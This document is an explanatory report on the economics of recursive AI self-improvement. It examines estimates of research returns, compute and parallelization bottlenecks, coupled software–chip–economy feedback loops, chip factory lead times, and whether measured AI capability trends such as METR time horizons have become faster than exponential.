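The starting figure of 30 days is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. The computing power used to train a leading AI system can later run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

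### Estimates from human research

Nobody has yet observed this loop running without people, so researchers estimate r from the work of human programmers and assume that AI systems doing the research would face the same returns.

The best data come from chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, a free chess program that contributors have improved since 2013. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength into efficiency, meaning how much less computing it needed to play equally well. They measured research input by the number of tests run per day on the network where contributors try out changes. Their best fit has λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83 (standard error 0.15). With these values, if Stockfish improved itself, each doubling of its efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last.

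A cruder method divides the growth rate of efficiency, 55% a year, by that of the number of tests, 23% a year, and gives a very different r of 2.4. This method is valid only once both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the engine began to evaluate positions with a neural network.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average rate of improvement. They used the number of people publishing papers on each subject as the input and began with a very wide range of possible values for r.

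| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Eth and Davidson start from these figures and give the most weight to computer vision. They raise the estimate, perhaps by up to a factor of two, because better training combines with other improvements, such as faster ways of running a trained system. They think it might double again because software also gives AI new abilities, which efficiency measures don't capture. They arrive at a range of about 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed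 hardware.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates such a loop. In the simulation, cognitive work grows in proportion to the level of software, while computing power for experiments stays constant. The central value of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone would make progress accelerate if people did nothing to slow it.

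Estimates of r for language models depend on how research input is measured. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first counted published papers and got a central estimate above 1, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. They then used OpenAI's staff numbers, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, and its spending on computing, which grew about 3.7-fold. With two thirds of the weight on computing, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96.

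Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach almost the same figure. They take both efficiency and research input to be tripling each year, so r is 1.

### Why an estimate near 1 settles little

All these estimates depend on which people and machines count as research input. For chess, Erdil and colleagues could have counted only the few people who work on leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in input lowers the estimated r. A narrow count can also leave out relevant research. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network. Language models use them, but the idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers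 misses that work. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out university research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated r.

Even a close match between input and progress does not prove that the input caused the progress, because people may put more effort into a program when it seems to be improving. The chess data do at least contain a statistical link between tests and progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for a similar link in Bloom and colleagues' figures for American productivity and could not rule out that research input had no effect.

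The growth of software efficiency is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold growth a year for the main stage of training and tenfold for all software improvements combined. Another study found growth of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but 1.5-fold for small ones. If research input triples each year, these four growth rates imply r values of 1, 2.1, 0.8 and 0.4, respectively.

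Most of the models also treat progress as an increase in the number of AI researchers, although people who expect an intelligence explosion usually imagine smarter researchers. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little. One researcher who is twice as able may contribute far more than two ordinary researchers, but nobody has good data on how much more.

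Near the threshold, a small error in r reverses the long-run forecast but has much less effect on the first year or so. If the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1, then with r = 0.9, software improves a thousandfold in about 14 months, and its growth keeps slowing. With r = 1.1, the same improvement takes about eight months, and the singularity comes after 16 months. In practice, r would fall as software approached its limits, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to think those limits are just above human ability.

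### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If the number of AI researchers multiplies while the chips stay the same, ideas may pile up untested. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this would stop the loop. They replace the number of researchers in the research equation with a combination of thinking and experimental computing. The result depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the two.

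| How easily thinking replaces computing | Condition for a singularity |
|---|---|
| Easily (ε above 1) | r above 1 |
| Moderately (ε = 1) | r times thinking's share of research input above 1 |
| With difficulty (ε below 1) | β below 0 |

The last condition is very demanding, because if β were below zero, a fixed number of human researchers could already produce a singularity. The middle condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill put thinking's share of research input at about a third, so r would have to be above 3, and all their estimates of r for AI software are below that.

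To measure ε, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing per employee. The companies did, which led to an estimate of 2.58 for ε. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the company's newest models. Under that assumption, the estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

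The same 27 observations lead to opposite conclusions because models grew so quickly. A unit of computing became much cheaper, but a full-sized experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-sized experiments never changes, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

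Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new algorithm can train a given model with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments. Thinking and experiments then both grow in proportion to A, and the condition for a singularity goes back to r > 1, whatever ε is. But this holds only if experiments can stay the same size. If they have to match the newest models in size, better algorithms make those models larger too, and the number of experiments that fixed chips can run does not rise.

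The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computation. AI researchers might also catch errors before an experiment starts, choose experiments better and stop them as soon as the result is clear. However, the finding that algorithms have improved faster for large models suggests that some improvements only work at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which software progress stops mattering once computing power stops growing. They also point out that researchers may have looked for large-scale improvements because they expected larger computers.

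Software progress could still be very fast despite a shortage of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a version of the formula with ε of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. At that speed, ten years of progress would take four months. But this cap is very sensitive to ε. If thinking and computing have equal weight, lowering ε to 0.5 reduces the cap from about 32-fold to twofold.

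### How many researchers can work at once

The research equation allows for duplicated work with a λ below 1, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is unrealistic. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

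AI research has similar limits. Many calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't finish any single experiment sooner. A million AI researchers would also need to follow different plans, learn from one another's results, and combine their work. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or machines can use at one time. Better tools, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling.

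There are three cases:

1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort. It then makes no difference, and r decides the outcome as before.
2. The ceiling rises more slowly than research effort, but faster than exponential growth would require. Growth still accelerates to a singularity, but more slowly.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

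Suppose that λ is 1, r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 30 days, and the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is proportional to A^p. With p = 1, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and the singularity comes on day 145. With p = 0.8, each takes 91% as long, and the singularity comes on day 340. With p = 2/3, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a singularity.

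Trammell gives several reasons why AI systems might work together on research better than people do. The systems can all start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records, so switching from people to AI could raise the ceiling a lot at once. They would presumably not leave to found competing companies, and each could become more intelligent. But at present, copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

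No one has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

### The time needed to train each new system

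A leading AI system can take months to train. If each generation can only design a slightly better successor, and every successor has to be trained, training time limits the speed of the feedback loop. By Ord's theorem, a singularity would be impossible if training always took at least some minimum time.

Eth and Davidson think training runs could get shorter. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, developers could train a system with ten times the effective computing in a third of the time. If the first run takes 60 days and every generation brings another 30-fold gain, the next runs take 20 days, then about a week, then about two days. Even an endless series of these runs would take only 90 days in total, so training time alone would not prevent a singularity.

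The assumption soon becomes extreme, because the eighth run would take 40 minutes and require software about 20 billion times as efficient as at the start. If a training run could not take less than a week, runs would stop getting shorter once software was 900 times as efficient as at the start. Some minimum is likely as long as the chips don't get faster because, as Trammell points out, some calculations must wait for others to finish.

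Developers can also improve a system by adjusting its existing model or giving it better tools, which takes less time than training a new model from scratch. We don't know how much these changes can improve a system before further progress requires a new model.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

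R = χ·a/σ

Here *a* measures how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of this effect that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The last term, σ, measures how quickly progress becomes harder. As with the loop gain, improvements grow from one cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

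In the research equation with fixed computing power, a is λ and σ is β, so R equals r if every gain gets through. The new element is χ, the share of the effect that gets through. If a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the effect gets through, R is 0.75. If better testing raises the share to 80%, R becomes 1.2, although the AI is no more capable. People can still take part, as long as they review and use AI's work efficiently.

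Rapid progress does not show whether R is above 1. More chips or researchers increase the progress made in each cycle, but they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. A laboratory can therefore advance quickly while R is below 1, and R can rise above 1 without any visible change. The length of the cycle also limits growth. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement grows by at most 20% every six months, however many researchers are at work.

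Feedback below the threshold can still bring large gains. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R never reaches 1, but AI gets 80% of the way to its ceiling after 74 years instead of 96. In the others, R rises above 1 for a time and then falls back as AI nears its ceiling. These times are only illustrative, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ for AI research.

Benchmark scores alone would not be enough to measure this feedback. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams a newer AI system and compare how much research they complete. It would also have to track which AI-generated improvements reach the next model, how long that takes and how much more work each new improvement requires. Data from one laboratory would not be enough, because laboratories learn from one another. If an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the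 other, then R, the average number of further improvements that each one leads to, is 0.7 within each laboratory but 1.1 across the pair.

### How much of AI research is automated

AI companies haven't published what share of their research AI does, but Cunningham and colleagues collect several partial measures from the companies and from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The latest are from July 2026.

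| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 to spring 2026 | up about eightfold |
| Anthropic researchers' own estimates of their productivity with AI | April 2026 | about 4 times as high |
| Technical workers' own estimates in a METR survey | May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as high |
| Research decisions on which Anthropic's best model beat people | April 2026 | 64%, compared with 50% for models from 2025 |
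| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI coding inside the company | six months to July 2026 | up 100-fold |

More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them. A 2025 study by METR researchers found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. OpenAI did not say how small its share had been before it grew 100-fold. AI systems usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still failed most of the complex debugging problems in the companies' tests.

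Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to check whether the loop could sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If r is 1, the loop gain exceeds 1 when one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives a loop gain just under 0.6.

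That figure is probably too high as an average, because staff are only one part of research input. If their share is a third, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%, and the loop gain is then about 0.2. But the gain may have risen recently. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold rise had come with the last four points, the gain over those points would be about 1.1 before allowing for the staff share. The threshold also depends on r. If software efficiency were growing tenfold a year while research input tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would be only about 7% a point, below the estimate of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, but was getting stronger.

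The equation with L = C·A describes a closed loop, in which AI does all the research. These figures describe AI working alongside human researchers, so the loop was not closed in mid-2026. But the feedback had clearly begun, because AI was helping to build its successors. Most of these measures were rising quickly, so they probably understate how much AI does by late 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

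Until AI can do every research task, the tasks left to people can also limit how fast this loop runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better technology: each chip can do more research, and a smaller share of tasks requires people. If research tasks complement one another, the first effect can't sustain acceleration for long without the second.

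The same problem can arise between parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where it can easily check the result, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. If the low-level programs that run on AI chips already reach 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their efficiency. Progress may therefore come in spurts that end when the easy tasks are done, unless AI also learns to speed up work on the hard ones.

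## Software, chips and output feeding one another

The software loop may be too weak to accelerate by itself, but better AI can also help design chips, better chips run more AI, and higher output pays for more of both. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when such loops accelerate together even though each would slow down alone. They call growth "explosive" once it becomes super-exponential, whatever its percentage rate.

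### Two weak loops that accelerate together

Their simplest example has two kinds of research. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the computing power that a dollar of chips provides. Leaving out constants, the equations are

growth rate of S = H^a / S^p

growth rate of H = S^b / H^q

Here p and q are positive and measure diminishing returns in each field. The exponents a and b measure spillovers, the effect of progress in one field on the speed of research in the other. If chips stopped improving, software progress would slow, and vice versa.

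One extra doubling of H leads to a/p extra doublings of S, and each of these leads to b/q extra doublings of H. Growth therefore accelerates if the product of the spillovers, a·b, is greater than the product of the diminishing returns, p·q. For example, if p and q are both 1, a is 0.6 and b is 2, chips help software too little to offset software's diminishing returns, but software helps chips enough that growth still accelerates, because a·b is 1.2 and p·q is 1.

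When AI does research, both spillovers come from the size of the AI workforce. A fixed budget runs a number of AI workers proportional to S·H, because better software and better chips each allow more of them. Let AI do a share f_S of the tasks in software research and f_H of those in chip research, and let β_S and β_H be the diminishing returns to ideas in the two fields. If the duplication parameter λ is 1, the growth rate of software is proportional to (S·H)^(f_S)/S^(β_S), and the equation for chips has the same form. The condition a·b > p·q becomes

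f_S·f_H > (β_S − f_S)·(β_H − f_H)

which simplifies to

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Each loop contributes a term, and the terms add up. With β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, automating half of software research contributes 0.5 and automating 12% of chip research contributes 0.6. Neither term reaches the threshold of 1 alone, but their sum is 1.1.

Forethought used the same additive rule in 2025 to combine its rough probabilities. It put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 75% for the two together. The figure rose to 90% with a third loop, in which robots build more chip factories and more robots. If the software and chip outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one loop could accelerate alone would be 82%, which is higher than the 75% for the two together. Forethought expects them to be correlated, because every loop would be weaker if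 extra intelligence did little for research.

### Adding the rest of the economy

The full model also includes ordinary production and general research, meaning research on technology other than AI software and chips. Higher output leads to more AI workers because the economy invests part of it in computing power to run them. The table shows the effect of one extra doubling of the AI workforce through each kind of work. Here f_Y and f_A are the automated shares of production and general research, and w is labour's share of income, which I take as 60% in the calculations below.

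| Where AI works | What one doubling of the AI workforce adds | Amount if AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Production | f_Y doublings of output | 1 |
| Software research | f_S/β_S doublings of software | 1 |
| Chip research | f_H/β_H doublings of chip performance | 5 |
| General research | f_A/(w·β_A) doublings of output | 0.54 |

The last column uses the values Davidson and colleagues take from historical data, with β about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research. General research has the extra factor w because better technology also leads to more investment in ordinary capital, which raises output further. With a labour share of 60%, each doubling of general technology eventually produces 1/0.6, or about 1.67, doublings of output.

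Each doubling of software, chip performance or output then doubles the AI workforce again. The loop gain is the sum of the four effects, and growth accelerates if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(w·β_A) > 1

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues state the condition in terms of money: every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

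Cunningham and colleagues give the general rule behind this sum. They put each accumulating quantity's effects on its own growth and on the growth of the others in a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. The rule works for any number of fields and any pattern of spillovers. In the example with half of software research and 12% of chip research automated, each field's effect on itself is below 1 (0.5 for software and 0.92 for chips), but the largest eigenvalue is 1.03, so growth accelerates.

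### How much automation would be enough

If AI did the same share of tasks in all four kinds of work, the sum would be 7.54 times that share and would pass the threshold of 1 at about 13%. If AI automated only software and chip research, it would need to do 17% of tasks in each. Chip research alone would require 20%, and production and general research together would require 65%. Software research alone would just reach the threshold if fully automated.

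Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total at the 13% threshold. Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. But under the condition above, it contributes five times as much as automating a task in final goods production, and about nine times as much as automating one in general research.

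Automation also raises growth before it reaches the threshold, but growth then settles at a new constant rate. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. A simplified calculation, in which the human workforce grows steadily and AI does a share f of every kind of work, multiplies long-run growth by

(1 − f)/(1 − 7.54·f)

By this calculation, growth is twice as fast as without AI at 7% automation, 3.7 times as fast at 10%, and nine times as fast at 12%. An economy just below the threshold could therefore grow extremely fast while its growth remained exponential.

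### Which estimates matter most

The next table recalculates the thresholds after changing one value of β at a time.

| Change | All four kinds of work | Software and chip research | Chip research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| Software β = 0.5 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 50% |
| Software β = 2 | 14% | 18% | 20% | impossible |
| General β = 6.2 | 14% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
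| Chip β = 0.33 | 18% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| Chip β = 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling β for software or general research raises the first threshold by only about one percentage point. Changing β for chips has a much larger effect. A chip β of 0.33 corresponds to Forethought's figure of about 3 for the returns to human thinking in chip research, rather than its figure of 5 for all inputs together.

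A β of 1 would be a much larger change, but recent manufacturing plans give some reason to consider it. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's N2 process entered volume production in late 2025 and its successor, A14, should follow in 2028. TSMC expects A14 to increase chip density by close to 20% and speed by 10% to 15% at the same power. Density would then grow by roughly 7% a year, compared with about 35% under Moore's law. If research effort still grew by 7% a year, its average from 1971 to 2014, β would be about 1.

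Density is only part of chip performance. A14 should also use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and engineers can improve a chip's design without a new manufacturing process. One generation at one company can't establish a new value of β. But the 13% threshold depends on extra research effort improving chips as much as it did over the past half century, and this comparison makes that doubtful.

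### The simulation with a singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. With parameters that match recent trends in AI progress, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. Their summary describes two of these trends. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012.

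Full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 to the condition, which alone would give exponential growth. The 5% automation elsewhere makes growth faster than exponential by adding 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from chip research.

In this scenario the software estimate matters more than the chip estimate. Any software β above about 1.5 would remove the singularity. At 2, the pessimistic end of Forethought's range, the sum would fall to 0.83 and growth would slow. If the chip β were 1 instead of 0.2, the sum would still be 1.13, and growth would accelerate less strongly.

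Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative calculation and leave out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. The six years therefore come from one favourable set of assumptions, and the model gives very different times under other assumptions.

### Whether growth accelerates and when it explodes

The condition determines only whether the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson and colleagues note that, near the threshold, output may take "many decades" to become infinite.

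The version with only software and chips shows how much the time can vary. On the path where both become infinite together, the AI workforce grows like a single quantity with the feedback exponent

B = (f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H − 1)/(1/β_S + 1/β_H)

With the paper's values, the denominator is 6. The table assumes that AI does the same share of both kinds of research, and that the AI workforce starts growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which would double it every eight months if the rate stayed constant.

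| Share of research that AI does | Loop gain | Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.02 | 0.2% | 300 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2% | 30 |
| 50% | 3 | 21% | 3 |
| 100% | 6 | 44% | 1.2 |

Raising the automated share of research from 17% to 20% brings the singularity forward by 270 years. Nobody could measure that share so precisely, let alone β, so even if we knew that an economy had passed the threshold, we could say very little about when the singularity would occur. At 17%, the economy's growth would also be practically indistinguishable from exponential growth for decades.

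### How strongly AI raises output

The loops through production and general research work only if better AI raises output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. AI could become much better at optimising programs without becoming much better at running a hospital. Software progress would then accelerate without output doing so, and the extra money for chips would have to come from somewhere else.

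Evidence that AI raises output was still weak in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These results reflect past systems and slow adoption, so the effect could still grow, but they are not evidence that the feedback loop through the whole economy was already strong.

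A smaller version of the loop can run through a single AI company. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more computing power for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, and AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. One company can also buy more chips without greatly changing their price, but the whole economy can't.

However, most of these companies' spending comes from investors rather than current revenue. Investors who expect profits can therefore pay for chips before AI has raised output, which speeds up the loop. But the loop could also weaken suddenly if they changed their minds.

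Higher output can accelerate AI even without better algorithms. More computing power makes models more capable, more capable models raise output, and the extra output buys more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop and a similar one through data in their version of the condition. But they calibrate only the software loop, mainly for simplicity and because the larger economic loops are slower.

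### The time needed to build chip factories

TSMC, which makes many of the most advanced AI chips, shows how slow the economic loop can be. In April 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". A decision to expand can therefore take three to five years to have its full effect, so a singularity in six years would leave time for one or at most two rounds of factory building.

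Spending more does little to shorten the wait. TSMC planned to spend close to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. The market research firm TrendForce puts the company's spending at $40.9 billion in 2025 and $29.8 billion in 2024, and reports that Wei expected the 2026 spending to add little to output that year and only marginally in 2027.

Despite these delays, computing power has been doubling every seven months. Some growth can come from existing factories. TSMC is converting equipment from an older process to make more advanced chips and is getting more output from its present plants. Factories ordered years ago also keep opening. TSMC expects new plants in Taiwan and Arizona to start volume production in 2027 and one in Japan in 2028. These sources can sustain rapid growth for a time, but they don't enable a sudden improvement in AI to produce a matching increase in factories.

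The condition adds up all the loops as if they were equally quick, but the generation times Ord gives range from seconds, for improving the programs around a model, to decades, for a new chip-making technique. In the simulated scenario, the software contribution of 1 would arrive first and most of the remaining 0.33 later. Growth might therefore be close to exponential for the first year or two, even though all the loops together are strong enough to make it faster than exponential.

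Delays would also reduce how fast the economic loop could grow. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's investment formula, an average delay of four years cuts growth from 100% a year to 39%. Local opposition can delay construction or stop projects altogether. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Automation that outruns the bottlenecks

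The thresholds also depend on how easily AI can substitute for human work. The benchmark model multiplies the outputs of tasks together, so AI keeps the same weight in production however abundant it becomes. If tasks complement one another more strongly, AI's contribution becomes less valuable as AI becomes more abundant, which Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening".

Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in every kind of work, which makes the sum 1.51. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI's weight falls as its output grows. If people keep doing the same amount of work, an increase of about 64% in AI's work lowers its weight from 20% to 13%, and growth stops accelerating. A tenfold increase lowers the weight to 2.4% and the sum to 0.18. A fixed set of automated tasks would therefore produce a brief acceleration rather than a singularity.

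Davidson and colleagues extend the model by letting AI keep taking over new tasks, and find that growth can become explosive despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The formula for output from many tasks gives a rough idea of how fast that is. The table starts with AI doing 20% of tasks and shows the share it must reach to keep its weight at 20%, if the human workforce stays constant and freed workers move to the remaining tasks.

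| Growth of the AI workforce | Share of tasks needed if elasticity is 0.5 | Share needed if elasticity is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 44% | 56% |
| 100-fold | 71% | 86% |
| 1,000-fold | 89% | 97% |

If the number of chips more than triples and software becomes three times as efficient each year, the AI workforce grows about tenfold annually. AI would then have to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing about 90% or more within three years. Even Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on the computer industry starts with machines taking over only 4% of the remaining tasks a year.

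If the AI workforce grew more slowly, tasks would not have to be automated as fast, but the singularity would come later. AI's weight could also fall from 20% to 13%, which is still enough with the paper's parameter values, but that allows only a short delay in automating new tasks. The required pace is more plausible in software research, where AI can already attempt most kinds of work on a computer, than in building chip factories, where it would also need capable robots.

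## Has measured AI progress become faster than exponential?

By most measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. A single change from one steady rate to a higher one would explain that without super-exponential growth. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the rate is still rising, but the measurements cover only a few years, and the tests have changed during that time.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

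METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve of how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

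METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do everything a person can do in two hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check most of the answers. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon was measured at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

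The table lists the doubling times that METR has reported.

| Date of report | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | original | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | original | 165 days |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | revised | 131 days |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | original | 109 days |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | revised | 89 days |
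| November 2026 | recent public models | new, with much longer tasks | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much measured progress depends on the choice of tasks. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Progress since 2023 therefore looked faster, although the models had not changed.

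Doubling times got shorter up to the end of 2025. On the revised tasks, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The average doubling took 5.7 months in the first interval and 3.7 months in the second. The old tasks show the same pattern, with doubling times of 6.9 and 3.8 months.

It is less clear that doubling times have continued to shorten. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. This doubling time is hardly shorter than 3.7 months, and longer than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) that METR gave in January for models since 2024. But the tasks differ, so these figures can't settle the question.

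The old and new horizons can't be joined into one series. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks. METR later marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. An increase from 12 to 27 hours is little more than one doubling in over eight months, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months implies more than two. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high or the new tasks give the same model a shorter horizon.

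Errors in timing the human workers matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people take. Some adjustments changed the horizons by a factor of more than two, but none changed the doubling time by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more able people, which would change the doubling time, but the analysis could not test for this.

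### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used to measure gains in AI's ability. A mathematics index that Epoch AI built for comparison with it shows how such a scale works. If p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, its odds of success are

p/(1 − p) = e^(a·(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by a constant factor. A steady gain in points per year is therefore exponential growth in the odds, and faster-than-exponential growth would show up as a line that bends upwards.

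Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a bend in four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Two straight lines described the first three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

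Two straight lines mean exponential growth at one rate, then at a higher one. But several curves that bend upwards continuously fitted almost as well. The eight curves didn't include the ordinary hyperbola, which has the form −log(T − t)/B on a logarithmic scale. METR tested a hyperbola in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better, but few reasoning models existed then.

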